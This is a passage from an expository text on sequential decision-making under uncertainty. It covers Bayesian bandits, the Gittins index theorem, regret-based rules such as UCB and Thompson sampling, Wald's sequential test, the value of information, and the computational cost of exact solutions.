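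The problem had a reputation for being impossible. The British mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that it had so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

If the player has an independent flat prior for each arm, the information state consists of four counts: the successes and failures on arm 1, s₁ and f₁, and those on arm 2, s₂ and f₂. The chance that arm i succeeds next is p_i = (s_i + 1)/(s_i + f_i + 2). Let V_N be the highest expected number of successes in the N rounds left. Then V_N(s₁, f₁, s₂, f₂) is the larger of

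p₁[1 + V_{N−1}(s₁ + 1, f₁, s₂, f₂)] + (1 − p₁)V_{N−1}(s₁, f₁ + 1, s₂, f₂)

and

p₂[1 + V_{N−1}(s₁, f₁, s₂ + 1, f₂)] + (1 − p₂)V_{N−1}(s₁, f₁, s₂, f₂ + 1),

with V_0 = 0. Each choice changes only two of the counts, which is how the recursion includes the effect of actions on learning.

For example, suppose arm 1 has 10 successes and 8 failures, arm 2 is untried, and two rounds remain. Arm 1 has the higher estimated chance of success, 0.55 against 0.50. But playing arm 2 first gives 1.108 expected successes, compared with 1.100 for playing arm 1 first. This is because a success on arm 2 raises its estimated chance to 2/3, and after a failure the player can switch to arm 1.

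The optimal policy has no simple formula when both arms are unknown. However, Berry (1972) proved in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* that, with independent arms and a fixed number of rounds, a player who chooses the best arm to play and succeeds should play it again. A failure doesn't always call for a switch, because one failure barely changes the estimate for an arm with a long record.

### A price for each arm

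A natural way to value an uncertain option is to find the sure payment that would be equally attractive. In the two-game example with two rounds left, game A would have to yield 0.0283 nats per round for the gambler to skip B, which corresponds to a 62% chance of winning A. With three rounds left, it would have to yield 0.0539 nats per round, which corresponds to a 66% chance. The unknown game B is worth more when more rounds remain, even though its current estimate is the same.

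*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this idea with a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved. Someone may keep the contents of only one of three boxes. One box is open and contains $10, and the other two are closed and cost $1 each to open. The first closed box contains $14 with probability 0.5, the second contains $18 with probability 0.2, and either may be empty.

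Someone who finds an empty box can still open the other. With that option included, starting with the second box is worth $11.40, compared with $11.30 for starting with the first. Looking only one step ahead gives the wrong order, because if the person could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an expected result of $11.00 against $10.60.

A better method is to calculate, for each box, the amount of money in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals its cost. For the first box this amount is $12, because 0.5 × (14 − 12) = 1. For the second it is $13, because 0.2 × (18 − 13) = 1. The best policy is to open the boxes in descending order of this amount and stop when the money in hand exceeds the amount for every closed box.

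John Gittins and David Jones found that the same approach solves bandit problems with any number of arms. In their theorem, the player plays one arm at a time. That arm pays a reward and changes state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, while the other arms stay as they are. The arms are independent, and the player maximises the expected total of all future rewards, discounted by a constant factor β per round. The best policy is then always to play the arm with the highest Gittins index. For an arm in state x, the index is

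G(x) = max over τ of E[r_0 + βr_1 + … + β^{τ−1}r_{τ−1}] / E[1 + β + … + β^{τ−1}],

where r_t is the reward from the arm's play number t + 1 and τ is a rule for when to stop playing it. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to that point, and the denominator is the expected discounted number of plays.

For example, a machine might either pay $1 on every play, with probability 0.1, or never pay. The best stopping rule is to try it once and continue only if it pays. With β = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.1 × 10 = $1 and the expected discounted number of plays is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. The index is 1/1.9, or about 53 cents. The player should therefore prefer this machine to one that always pays 50 cents, even though its first play yields only 10 cents on average.

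The index theorem breaks a problem with many arms into one problem per arm. It also shows how much an uncertain arm gains from what the player might learn. A table in Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives the indices for drugs that either succeed or fail, with β = 0.9 and a flat prior. A drug with one success and two failures has a posterior mean of 0.400 and an index of 0.5163. One with five successes and six failures has a mean of 0.462 and an index of 0.5156. The next patient should get the first drug because its index is higher, although it is less likely to work. Weber's slides give the means as 0.429 and 0.467, which appears to count the prior twice, but the first drug's mean is still lower.

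### Why the highest index wins

Weber's *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992) proves the theorem with an intuitive argument about fees. Suppose a casino charges a fee for each play of an arm. The fair fee, which equals the arm's Gittins index, is the highest at which a player would play the arm at least once if free to stop at any time afterwards.

If bad results lower the index below the fee, the player would rather stop, so the casino cuts the fee to the new index to make it just worth continuing. The casino never raises a fee, even after good results. With these fees, a player can at best break even in expectation on any one arm. Moving between arms can't create an expected profit either, because the arms are independent and an arm doesn't change while it isn't being played. Every policy's expected discounted reward is therefore at most its expected discounted fees.

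The next step is to find the policy under which the player pays the most in fees. Each arm's fees never rise, and they depend only on that arm's own results. In Weber's example, one arm's successive fees are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5 and 3, and the other's are 20, 15, 7, 4, 2 and 2. Later payments count for less, so the discounted total is largest when the player pays the highest fees first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7 and so on. A player who always chooses the arm with the highest index pays the fees in this order.

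That player also breaks even, because they leave an arm only when its fee has just fallen. Their expected reward therefore equals the largest total of fees that any player could pay. No player can expect to earn more than they pay in fees, so no other policy has a higher expected reward.

### Discounted log-growth

The theorem applies to the two-game example if the gambler discounts future log-growth. Each game is an arm whose state is its record of wins and losses. Attending a game with estimated chance p earns L(p) nats on average, because the gambler stakes the Kelly fraction. This reward depends only on that game's record, not on the gambler's wealth, and the other game's record stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover power utility in the same way, because the results of successive bets multiply instead of adding.

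Discounting with β = 0.9 is equivalent to giving the casino a 10% chance of closing for good after each round. Total discounted log-growth is then the expected total log-growth before it closes.

Game A earns 0.0201 nats every round, so that is its index. For game B, attending exactly two rounds earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.0566 = 0.0510 discounted nats in 1.9 discounted rounds, or 0.0268 per discounted round. Attending three rounds raises this to 0.0449. B's index is the highest such figure over all stopping rules, so it is at least 0.0449, and the gambler should attend B first. The gambler could use the same table of indices for ten unknown games if their priors were independent and flat.

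### Deadlines and linked arms

The index rule can fail if play stops after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose one machine pays nothing on its first play, $9 on its second and nothing afterwards. Another pays $5 on its first play and nothing afterwards. With two rounds left, the best average payment per play is $4.50 from the first machine and $5 from the second, so the index rule plays the second machine first. That leaves one round, which isn't enough to collect the $9. The index rule earns $5, while playing the first machine twice earns $9.

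With no deadline and β = 0.9, it is better to start with the $5 machine. That order is worth 5 + 0.81 × 9 = $12.29, compared with 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 5 = $12.15 for the other order. Delay reduces the value of all the waiting machine's payouts by the same proportion, but the $9 is still collected.

The index rule can also fail on machines whose payments aren't fixed. Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives counterexamples in which the player learns the average rewards of two arms from noisy results, and corrects an earlier claim that the rule was optimal there. Banks and Sundaram credit Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt with proving in 1985 that the theorem requires discounting by a constant factor. Bradt and colleagues showed that the case of one known arm is an exception. With a fixed number of rounds, the player should choose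 the unknown arm as long as its index exceeds the known arm's reward, then switch for good.

Linked arms cause a different difficulty, because playing one arm can reveal something about another. Suppose exactly one of ten machines, numbered 1 to 10, always pays $1 and the others never pay. An eleventh machine's payout in cents is the good machine's number. With β = 0.9, each of the ten starts with an index of 53 cents, while the eleventh, judged on its own, can't have an index above 10 cents. A player who follows the indices tries the ten machines in turn and earns $6.51 on average. Playing the eleventh machine once and then switching to the good one earns $9.06 on average.

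Other links between the arms make foresight unnecessary. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) discusses a bandit in which the player knows the two arms' success probabilities but not which arm has which. If the two possibilities are equally likely at the start, it is always best to play the arm that currently seems better, though this was surprisingly hard to prove. The reason is clear when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, because a success on one arm is then exactly as strong evidence as a failure on the other. Both arms therefore provide the same information, and learning is effectively passive.

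Chernoff thought this result made the problem a poor model of the conflict between immediate gain and information. His criticism applies only to this version, because the conflict returns when the arms are independent. Kelley (1974), in *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, considered any two possible pairs of probabilities and found exactly when the myopic rule is optimal.

The theorem also requires unplayed arms to stay unchanged. For example, a drug's index can fall if the drug becomes less effective while doctors are using another one. Whittle proposed a similar index for such problems in 1988, but it isn't always optimal.

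### Regret

A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected reward averaged over the prior. The other main approach uses no prior and aims to keep regret low whatever the true probabilities are. For a given set of probabilities, regret is the expected reward the player loses compared with someone who knows the best arm from the start.

Robbins began with the rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. If each head pays $1 and the coins land heads 70% and 40% of the time, this rule earns 60 cents per toss in the long run, compared with 55 cents for choosing at random and 70 cents for always using the better coin. For the worst pair of coins, the rule earns 17.2 cents less per toss than always using the better coin, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

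Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss tends to zero for any two coins. The player uses the coin with the better average so far, except on certain tosses assigned in advance to each coin. For example, the player might use the first coin on tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the second on tosses 2, 11, 101 and so on. These forced tosses never stop, so the player eventually learns both probabilities, but they become so rare that their effect on the average loss tends to zero.

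A vanishing average loss is a weak guarantee because a player can waste the first million rounds and still achieve it. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins found a sharper standard in 1985. They considered rules whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, n, whatever the true averages are, and showed that this regret must grow at least in proportion to ln n. For normally distributed rewards with a variance of one, such a rule has to try an arm whose average is Δ below the best about 2 ln(n)/Δ² times when n is large. If Δ is 0.5, that is about 55 tries in a thousand rounds and 111 in a million.

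Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules achieve this rate of growth by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward. In the version that Lattimore describes, the bonus in round t for an arm with T earlier plays is √(α ln t / T), where α is a constant above 2. With α = 3, the bonus in round 100 is 0.39 for an arm with 90 earlier plays and 1.24 for an arm with 9. While an arm goes unplayed, its bonus grows slowly until the player tries it again.

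In Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, the player instead draws a possible success probability for each arm from its posterior every round and plays the arm with the highest draw. The player therefore chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. The method requires a prior but no calculation of future values. Lattimore lists it with UCB among the rules that have regret guarantees for a finite number of rounds.

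In the two-game example, the gambler could use Thompson sampling to choose the game and still stake the Kelly fraction at the posterior mean. Game B is better than A if its chance of winning is above 0.6 or below 0.4. This has probability 0.8 under the flat prior, so the gambler chooses B in the first round 80% of the time. In the last round, the gambler still sometimes chooses the game that looks worse, even though the information is no longer useful. The expected total growth is 0.0443 nats, which is better than the myopic rule's 0.0403 but well below the optimal 0.0566.

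### What does each approach guarantee?

A Bayes-optimal player may abandon the better arm for good. Suppose one arm is known to succeed 65% of the time, the other arm's success rate has a flat prior, and the discount factor β is 0.9. In Weber's table, the unknown arm starts with an index of 0.703, so the player tries it. If it fails, its index falls to 0.500, and the player switches to the known arm and never returns. If it succeeds and then fails, its index is 0.635, which is still below 0.65, so the player again switches for good.

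If the unknown arm actually succeeds 80% of the time, these two outcomes have a combined probability of 36%. In either case, the player loses 0.15 successes per round on average for as long as play continues. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected regret from these cases alone is about 54 successes, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

This doesn't mean the player has made a mistake. With β = 0.9, the first 22 rounds carry about 90% of the total weight, so the player has little reason to give up growth now for information that would mainly help later. The policy is also optimal only on average over the prior, under which a true probability of 80% is no more likely than one of 20%. UCB prevents permanent neglect whatever the true probability is, but it may explore too much for someone with few rounds left or a good prior.

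The two approaches become more alike as the future matters more. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) explains why the Gittins index resembles an upper confidence bound for a very patient player. Such a player can explore an arm for a long time while losing little relative to the total reward, then keep it only if it proves to be worth more than its fee. The fair fee must therefore be high enough that the arm is unlikely to be worth more.

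Lattimore proves a related result for a fixed number of rounds, n, and normally distributed rewards. If the player starts with no information about the arms and recalculates the index for the number of rounds left, regret grows only in proportion to ln n. A similar guarantee holds for the Bayes-optimal policy when there are two arms. The index's bonus for uncertainty shrinks to zero as the last round approaches, while UCB's bonus for an unplayed arm keeps growing. In Lattimore's experiments, an easily computed approximation to the index had lower regret than both UCB and Thompson sampling, though a newer UCB rule, OCUCB, did slightly better.

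*Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* describes simpler index rules, by Lai and Fu Chang, that are asymptotically optimal by both standards as the number of rounds grows or the discount factor approaches one. The choice of approach still matters when only a few rounds are left, as the difference between 0.0443 and 0.0566 nats in the two-game example shows.

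## How should a limited number of observations be allocated?

A laboratory test or an opinion poll costs money and yields only information, whereas a bandit player can earn something from every play. The decision-maker must choose whether to make another observation before acting and, if there are several sources, which one to use.

Let U(π) be the expected payoff of the best available action for someone with belief π. Suppose source i charges c_i per observation and leads to the new belief π_i. With N observations left,

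V_N(π) = max { U(π), max over i of (E[V_{N−1}(π_i)] − c_i) },

and V_0(π) = U(π). The value is the better of acting now and acting well after one more observation, minus its cost.

### When to stop tossing a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone has to guess which, loses $100 for a wrong guess, and may first toss the coin as often as they like at $1 a toss. If π is the probability that the coin favours heads, the lowest expected loss is

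J(π) = min { 100π, 100(1 − π), 1 + E[J(π′)] },

where π′ is the belief after another toss. The three terms are the expected losses from guessing that the coin favours tails, guessing that it favours heads, and tossing again.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* derives the shape of the best policy from this equation. As in the machine problem, the expected loss of every plan for tossing and guessing is linear in π. The loss from tossing again, h(π), is the minimum over plans that begin with a toss, so it is concave. At π = 0 it equals $1, the price of one unnecessary toss, while guessing tails costs nothing. The difference 100π − h(π) is therefore convex and starts below zero, so the beliefs at which guessing tails beats tossing form a single interval starting at 0. The same argument gives an interval ending at 1 for guessing heads. Between the two intervals,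 the player should keep tossing.

Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the lead of one side over the other matters, so the policy is to stop when the lead reaches some number k. The chance of a wrong guess is then 1/(1 + 1.5^k). The lead moves towards the correct side by 0.2 per toss on average, which gives the average number of tosses.

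| Lead at which tossing stops | Chance of a wrong guess | Average number of tosses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | $50.00 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 1.0 | $41.00 |
| 2 | 30.8% | 3.8 | $34.62 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 8.1 | $31.00 |
| 4 | 16.5% | 13.4 | $29.90 |
| 5 | 11.6% | 19.2 | $30.82 |

The player should stop at a lead of four. If a toss cost $2, it would be best to stop at a lead of two, and almost a third of guesses would be wrong. Someone who had to fix the number of tosses in advance would do best with 11, at an expected loss of $35.65. To be wrong no more than 16.5% of the time, they would need 23 tosses, while someone who can stop early needs 13.4 on average.

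When the number of tosses is limited, the player should settle for less evidence as the limit approaches. With ten or more tosses left, the player should toss again if the lead is three or less. With three to nine left, a lead of three is enough to stop. With two left, a lead of two is enough, and the player should use a final toss only if heads and tails are level. The lecture notes *Sequential hypothesis testing* prove that the two stopping thresholds can only move closer together as a deadline approaches, because the option to continue becomes less valuable. The notes also show that the best policy uses at most 50 tosses on average, because each toss costs $1 and guessing at once costs $50 on average.

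### Wald's test

The mathematician Abraham Wald reached this kind of rule by another route. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were working on a testing problem at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, and Wald solved it with the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and stops when the ratio leaves a fixed range. For the coin, the ratio is 1.5 to the power of the lead, so stopping at a lead of four means stopping when the ratio reaches about 5.06 or its reciprocal.

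Wald's test requires only limits on the two kinds of error, not a prior or losses. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or smaller error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof uses the Bayesian problem. For any prior, one can choose losses and a sampling cost that make a given ratio test the best policy. If another test had no larger error probabilities and needed fewer tosses on average when the coin favours heads, it would do better under a prior that gives almost all its weight to that coin, which would contradict the ratio test's optimality.

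Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general problem of whether to stop and act or keep sampling, and gave explicit solutions for two actions when each observation costs the same. They worked backward from the last possible observation. Bellman began to study multistage decisions the same year. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, give a new proof for coins like this one, whose two possible biases lie equally far above and below one half.

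### When the most informative next look is the wrong one

A simpler rule would compare guessing now with guessing after exactly one more toss. The first toss lowers the expected loss from $50 to $40. The second either confirms the first result or leaves the player with no preference, so the chance of a wrong guess stays at 40%. The second toss is valuable only because it makes a third and fourth more useful, which the rule doesn't count. The rule therefore stops after one toss, with a total loss of $41 instead of $29.90.

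Two observations can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the extreme case, neither has any value alone. Suppose an even-money race depends on two fair, independent bits, and one team wins if they differ and the other if they match. Knowing one bit leaves the chances at 50%, so it adds nothing to log-growth. Knowing both makes the result certain and adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Krause and Guestrin (2012) use this example in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*.

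Suppose each bit costs 10% of the gambler's current wealth, or 0.105 nats. A one-step rule buys neither, because one bit alone has a cost and no benefit. The recursion starts with the last purchase. Once the gambler has one bit, buying the other is worth 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588 nats, so buying the first is worth 0.588 − 0.105 = 0.482 nats. A gambler who starts with $1 has 81 cents after buying both bits and $1.62 after betting on the race. Buying both is worthwhile whenever they cost less than 0.693 nats in total. Looking two steps ahead is enough here, but if the race depended on whether ten bits had an odd sum, even a rule that looked nine steps ahead would buy none of them.

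The same weakness can make the rule choose the wrong source. Suppose the gambler may consult any two of three free sources: the two bits and a tipster who is right 60% of the time. The tip is worth 0.0201 nats, more than either bit alone, so a rule that always picks the most informative next source chooses the tip first. Adding either bit to the tip then gains nothing, and the gambler ends up with 3% of the 0.693 nats available.

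Statisticians call the choice of a series of experiments sequential experimental design. In its Bayesian form, the state is the current posterior and the number of experiments left, and the aim is often to leave as little uncertainty as possible:

W_N(π) = max over experiments e of E[W_{N−1}(π_e)], with W_0(π) = −H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the posterior and π_e is the posterior after experiment e. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) contrasts this approach with a rule that Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956: always run the experiment with the largest expected gain in information, and stop on reaching a target set in advance. A better sequence may begin with modest gains that give access to larger ones.

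For example, a searcher might be able to move only between neighbouring rooms and have time to search two. The lost object is in the room on the left with probability 0.2, in the room on the right with probability 0.1, and in the room beyond that with probability 0.5. Going left gives more information at first, 0.50 nats against 0.33, but that room leads to no others. Going right and continuing gives 0.94 nats in total and finds the object 60% of the time instead of 20%.

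### When returns diminish

Choosing the best next observation each time works well if observations have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity: adding an observation to a small collection helps at least as much as adding it to a larger collection that includes the small one. Krause and Guestrin prove that information gain has this property if the observations are independent once the quantities of interest are known, as with thermometers whose errors are unrelated. The two bits violate this condition because, once the gambler knows whether they differ, either one reveals the other.

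When observations have diminishing returns, the greedy rule, which always adds the observation with the largest immediate gain, achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. To see why, suppose the best plan uses k observations. Adding all of them to the greedy collection would close the gap between its value and the best value, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, so the greedy rule achieves at least 75% of the best gain with two observations and 67% with five.

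The greedy rule often does better than its guarantee. Suppose the temperature drifts randomly, a station will have exact readings at noon and midnight, and a sensor has enough battery for two more in between. The greedy rule takes the first at 6 pm, which halves the total variance over the period, and the second at 3 pm or 9 pm. Together, these two readings remove 62.5% of the variance. Readings at 4 pm and 8 pm would remove 66.7%, the most possible, so the greedy rule achieves 94% of the best result.

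Dynamic programming finds the best times because an exact reading separates the past from the future. Let u(i, j) be the total variance between readings at times i and j, and D_k(i) the smallest total variance after a reading at time i with k more to come. Then

D_k(i) = min over j of [u(i, j) + D_{k−1}(j)],

where D_0(i) is the variance from i to midnight if the sensor takes no more readings. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, developed methods of this kind for chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. Their methods find either the best fixed set of readings or the best plan that chooses each reading in light of earlier results.

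Reacting to results can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. Suppose a fault affected every lot in a production run of 1,000 from some unknown point onward. Testing the middle lot and then repeatedly halving the remaining range finds the first bad lot in at most ten tests. A fixed list of tests would have to include the first 999 lots to be sure of finding it, leaving out only the last, which is certain to be bad. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend the idea of diminishing returns to plans that react in this way. They require that the expected benefit of an observation, given the results so far, never rises as more results come in. If the expected benefit is also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the value of the best policy with the same number of observations. With twice as many observations as the best policy, it achieves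 at least 86% of that policy's value.

This guarantee allows for some error in the prior. If the decision-maker's probability for every possible state of the world is within 10% of the correct one, the greedy policy still achieves at least 56%. The guarantee is more sensitive to violations of the condition on benefits. It fails for the treasure hunts Golovin and Krause describe, in which groups of clues reveal a location only when combined, much like the two bits.

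### Dividing attention between sources

Choosing the best next observation, without planning further ahead, is sometimes exactly optimal. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2019) considers someone who wants to estimate a weighted sum of unknown quantities, each with its own source of information. In one example, a governor wants to know the number of cases in a disease outbreak and has a limited number of tests to divide among cities. The model assumes that the unknowns and the measurement errors are normally distributed. The governor can stop testing at any time, and with the same knowledge, deciding earlier is at least as good as deciding later.

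Suppose the case numbers in two cities are independent. If city i has weight α_i and current variance v_i, testing there lowers the variance of the weighted total at the rate (α_i v_i)². The governor should test only in the city with the larger α_i v_i until the two values are equal, and then divide the tests in proportion to the weights, which keeps them equal. With equal weights and variances of 6 and 1, all the tests go to the first city until its variance falls to 1, which takes 5/6 of a unit of time. After that, each city gets half. If the case numbers instead have a covariance of 2, the first stage lasts 2.5 units, because tests in the first city also reduce uncertainty about the second.

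Looking ahead would not improve this policy. With normal distributions, the test results change the governor's estimate and affect when to stop testing, but they don't change the estimate's variance, which depends only on how many tests each city has had. The myopic division gives the lowest possible variance at every moment, so the governor has the best available information whenever they stop, whatever decision they have to make.

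For two sources, Liang and colleagues find that the rule works for every decision problem exactly when the covariances of the two unknowns with the target add up to zero or more. This always holds if the weights are equal. It fails, for example, if the target is θ₁ + 4θ₂, the prior variances are 10 and 1, and the covariance is −3. High values of θ₁ then suggest low values of θ₂, so θ₁ is at first useful mainly as evidence about θ₂. In this example, the best way to begin depends on when the decision-maker expects to stop. If they have only a quarter of a unit of time, they should spend it all on θ₁, which lowers the variance of the target from 2 to 1.71, compared with 1.80 for θ₂. If they have a whole unit, they should spend it all on θ₂, which lowers the variance to 1.50. Spending the first quarter on θ₁ would leave it at 1.52 or more.

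Observations can strengthen each other without causing this conflict. Suppose one newspaper reports the cost of a policy plus an unknown bias, and another reports the cost minus the same bias. If the cost has variance 1 and the bias has variance 9, one exact report removes only 10% of the uncertainty about the cost, while both together remove all of it. The cost is the average of the two reports, so the weights are equal and the myopic division of attention is optimal. A reader still needs foresight to decide whether to start reading, since 10% alone may not be worth the effort. For three or more sources, Liang and colleagues prove similar results if all the sources are substitutes, if all are mild complements, or if the links between them are weak enough.

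A related rule, the knowledge gradient, chooses the measurement that is expected to raise the value of the best final choice the most. Suppose two products have estimated profits of $10 and $9, and a test of the second would change its estimate by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of $1. The test is worth about 8 cents because it rarely changes the choice. If the standard deviation were $2, the test would be worth 40 cents. Peter Frazier and colleagues showed in 2008 that this rule is optimal for choosing between two options with independent, normally distributed payoffs. With three or more options, the best policy is much harder to find, although the knowledge gradient does well in the long run. In the coin example, however, the second toss has a value of zero under this rule.

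### Looking for proof or disproof

In a 2019 model by the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Konrad Mierendorff, a decision-maker chooses between two actions and divides attention between two sources of evidence. There are two possible states of the world, and each source can prove a different one. The absence of proof from a source is evidence against the state it could prove.

A used-car buyer faces a simple version of this problem. Buying a faulty car or rejecting a sound one costs $1,000, and every inspection costs $50. One kind of inspection has a 50% chance of finding a fault if there is one. Another has a 50% chance of proving the car is sound if it is. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The buyer can repeat both kinds. Backward induction gives the following policy.

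| Probability that the car is sound | Best decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | Either inspection |
| 67% | Look for proof that it is sound |
| 80% or 89% | Look for a fault |
| 94% | Buy |

At 89%, the buyer is almost ready to buy, and only finding a fault could change that decision. At 67%, the buyer will probably need conclusive evidence anyway, so it is better to look for the kind that is more likely to turn up. A buyer following a one-step rule would wrongly look for a fault at 67%, because failing to prove the car sound would leave the buyer at 50% and no better able to decide.

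Che and Mierendorff find that this pattern holds in general. In news, this means that people with strong views follow outlets biased towards their own side, and would change their minds only if such an outlet reported against that side. People with moderate views follow outlets biased against the side they lean towards. In the model, this behaviour is the best use of limited attention, though it can look like prejudice.

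### Paying for attention by the nat

In the model of Jakub Steiner, Colin Stewart and Filip Matějka (2017), decision-makers can design any signal about a changing state of the world instead of choosing from a fixed list of sources. Acquiring the signal lowers their utility in proportion to the mutual information between the signal and the state, which is a common way to model the mental effort of paying attention.

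Suppose there are two equally likely states, a correct guess pays $1, and information costs $1 per nat. A signal that is right with probability p provides L(p) nats, as Kelly's wire did, so the decision-maker maximises p − L(p). The derivative of L(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and setting it equal to 1 gives the best signal, p = e/(1 + e), or 0.731. This signal costs 11 cents and raises the expected payoff, net of its cost, from 50 to 62 cents. With unequal starting probabilities, the decision-maker still learns just enough to end with a belief of 0.731 or 0.269, limits that act much like Wald's thresholds. If the belief is already outside that range, they guess without buying any information.

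This cost removes the problem of the two bits, because a gambler can buy a signal that reveals only whether the bits differ, without paying for either bit separately. Learning something in several steps costs the same in total as learning it at once, because mutual information adds up over successive signals. Liang and colleagues point out that this additivity lets Steiner's group reduce their dynamic problem to a series of static ones. In the solution, people lean towards a default action and respond to changes with a delay.

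Which model is better depends on why information is limited. An entropy cost is close to zero when someone checks something they are already almost sure of. This may suit a person glancing at a familiar road sign, but a laboratory charges the same for a test whatever the doctor already believes. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed budget when the limit is physical, such as the number of tests available in a day.

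### Channels with feedback

A sender can also use a recursion on beliefs to communicate over a noisy channel if feedback shows it everything the receiver gets, because it then knows the receiver's current belief about the message. One good method, belief matching, treats the message as a number between 0 and 1. At each use of a two-symbol channel, the sender signals whether the number lies above or below the median of the receiver's belief, which is what the receiver is still most unsure about. A wire that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.368 nats per use with or without feedback, because its errors don't depend on the past. If the channel has memory, a signal may also affect how well later ones get through, so finding the capacity requires a Bellman equation whose state is a belief and whose reward is the information sent at each use. Charalambous, Kourtellaris and Hadjicostis,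 in *Optimal Encoder and Control Strategies in Stochastic Control Subject to Rate Constraints*, extend belief matching to such channels, using directed information to measure the information sent. They also let the receiver use what it learns to control a system. Under certain conditions, the sender can keep using belief matching while dynamic programming finds the best control policy.

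## How large a problem can be solved?

A gambler who maximises expected log-growth and sees every result needs only the current posterior mean p to find the best stake, 2p − 1. Most other learning problems also require the values of later information states. Backward induction calculates a value for every state that could arise, so the number of states limits how large a problem a computer can solve exactly.

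### Counting information states

In a bandit with k arms and N rounds, the information state consists of 2k counts, the successes and failures on each arm. To count the possible states, write each one as a row of N stars, one per round, divided by 2k bars. The stars before the first bar are successes on arm 1, those between the first and second bars are failures on arm 1, and so on. The stars after the last bar are rounds still to be played. Each state matches exactly one arrangement of the N + 2k symbols, and the positions of the bars determine the arrangement. The number of states is therefore

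C(N + 2k, 2k) = (N + 2k)! / (N! (2k)!).

With one arm and two rounds, this gives C(4, 2) = 6. The six states are no results, one win, one loss, two wins, one of each, and two losses.

| Arms | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 5,151 | 501,501 |
| 2 | 10,626 | 4.6 million | 42 billion |
| 3 | 230,230 | 1.7 billion | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 138 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^41 |

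Solving a bandit problem with ten arms and 100 rounds would take nearly a million years at a billion states per second. Each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of states, which Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". A bandit has no physical state, so its states record only what the player has learned.

For a fixed number of arms k, the number of entries in the joint table grows roughly as N^(2k)/(2k)!, where N is the number of rounds. Going from 100 to 200 rounds multiplies it by about 15 with two arms and by about 400,000 with ten. This growth is polynomial in N, so a 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, overstates it by describing the computation as exponential in the number of rounds. A 2024 overview with the same title gives the rate as N^(2k) but still calls the calculation intractable. With discounting and independent arms, the Gittins index avoids the joint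 table.

Restricting the decisions can make the table much smaller. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) considers a trial that treats two patients at each stage, one with each treatment, so the only decision is when to stop. After k stages, the state is the number of successes on each treatment, so there are (k + 1)² possible states. A trial with up to 200 patients has about 349,000 states, compared with 70 million if the doctor can choose each patient's treatment.

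A cost per test can limit the size of the table even without a deadline. In one problem from *Selecting Computations* (2012), someone must choose between an option worth a known amount λ and one with an unknown success probability. Before choosing, they can test the unknown option at a cost of c per test. With a flat prior, the expected benefit of one more test after n tests is at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). This bound shrinks as n grows, so once it falls below c, no further test can be worth its cost. If λ is 0.5 and c is 0.001, the best policy never takes more than 247 tests, and a table of 30,876 states is enough.

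### Exact policies for two arms

Researchers long considered the two-armed problem too large to solve for realistic trials. According to Jacko, the largest computations reported before his own reached 25 rounds in 1964, on a computer with 54 kilobytes of memory, and 100 rounds in 1978, with little progress over the next 40 years. One group estimated in 2017 that a trial of 3,500 patients would need the world's most powerful supercomputer.

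Jacko's program solves the problem for 300 patients in 1.6 seconds, while programs by his colleagues and students took three to thirteen minutes. His program takes a few minutes for about 1,000 patients, a few hours for 2,000 and a few days for 4,000. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, it can store the complete policy for up to 1,440 patients. If the user needs only the value and the first decision, the program can discard later stages as it works backward, which raises the limit to 4,440 patients and about 16 trillion states.

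Exact solutions also make it possible to measure how much simpler rules lose. Jacko calculated each rule's regret by recursion instead of estimating it from simulations. The table gives the regret, in successes lost, for two pairs of success probabilities.

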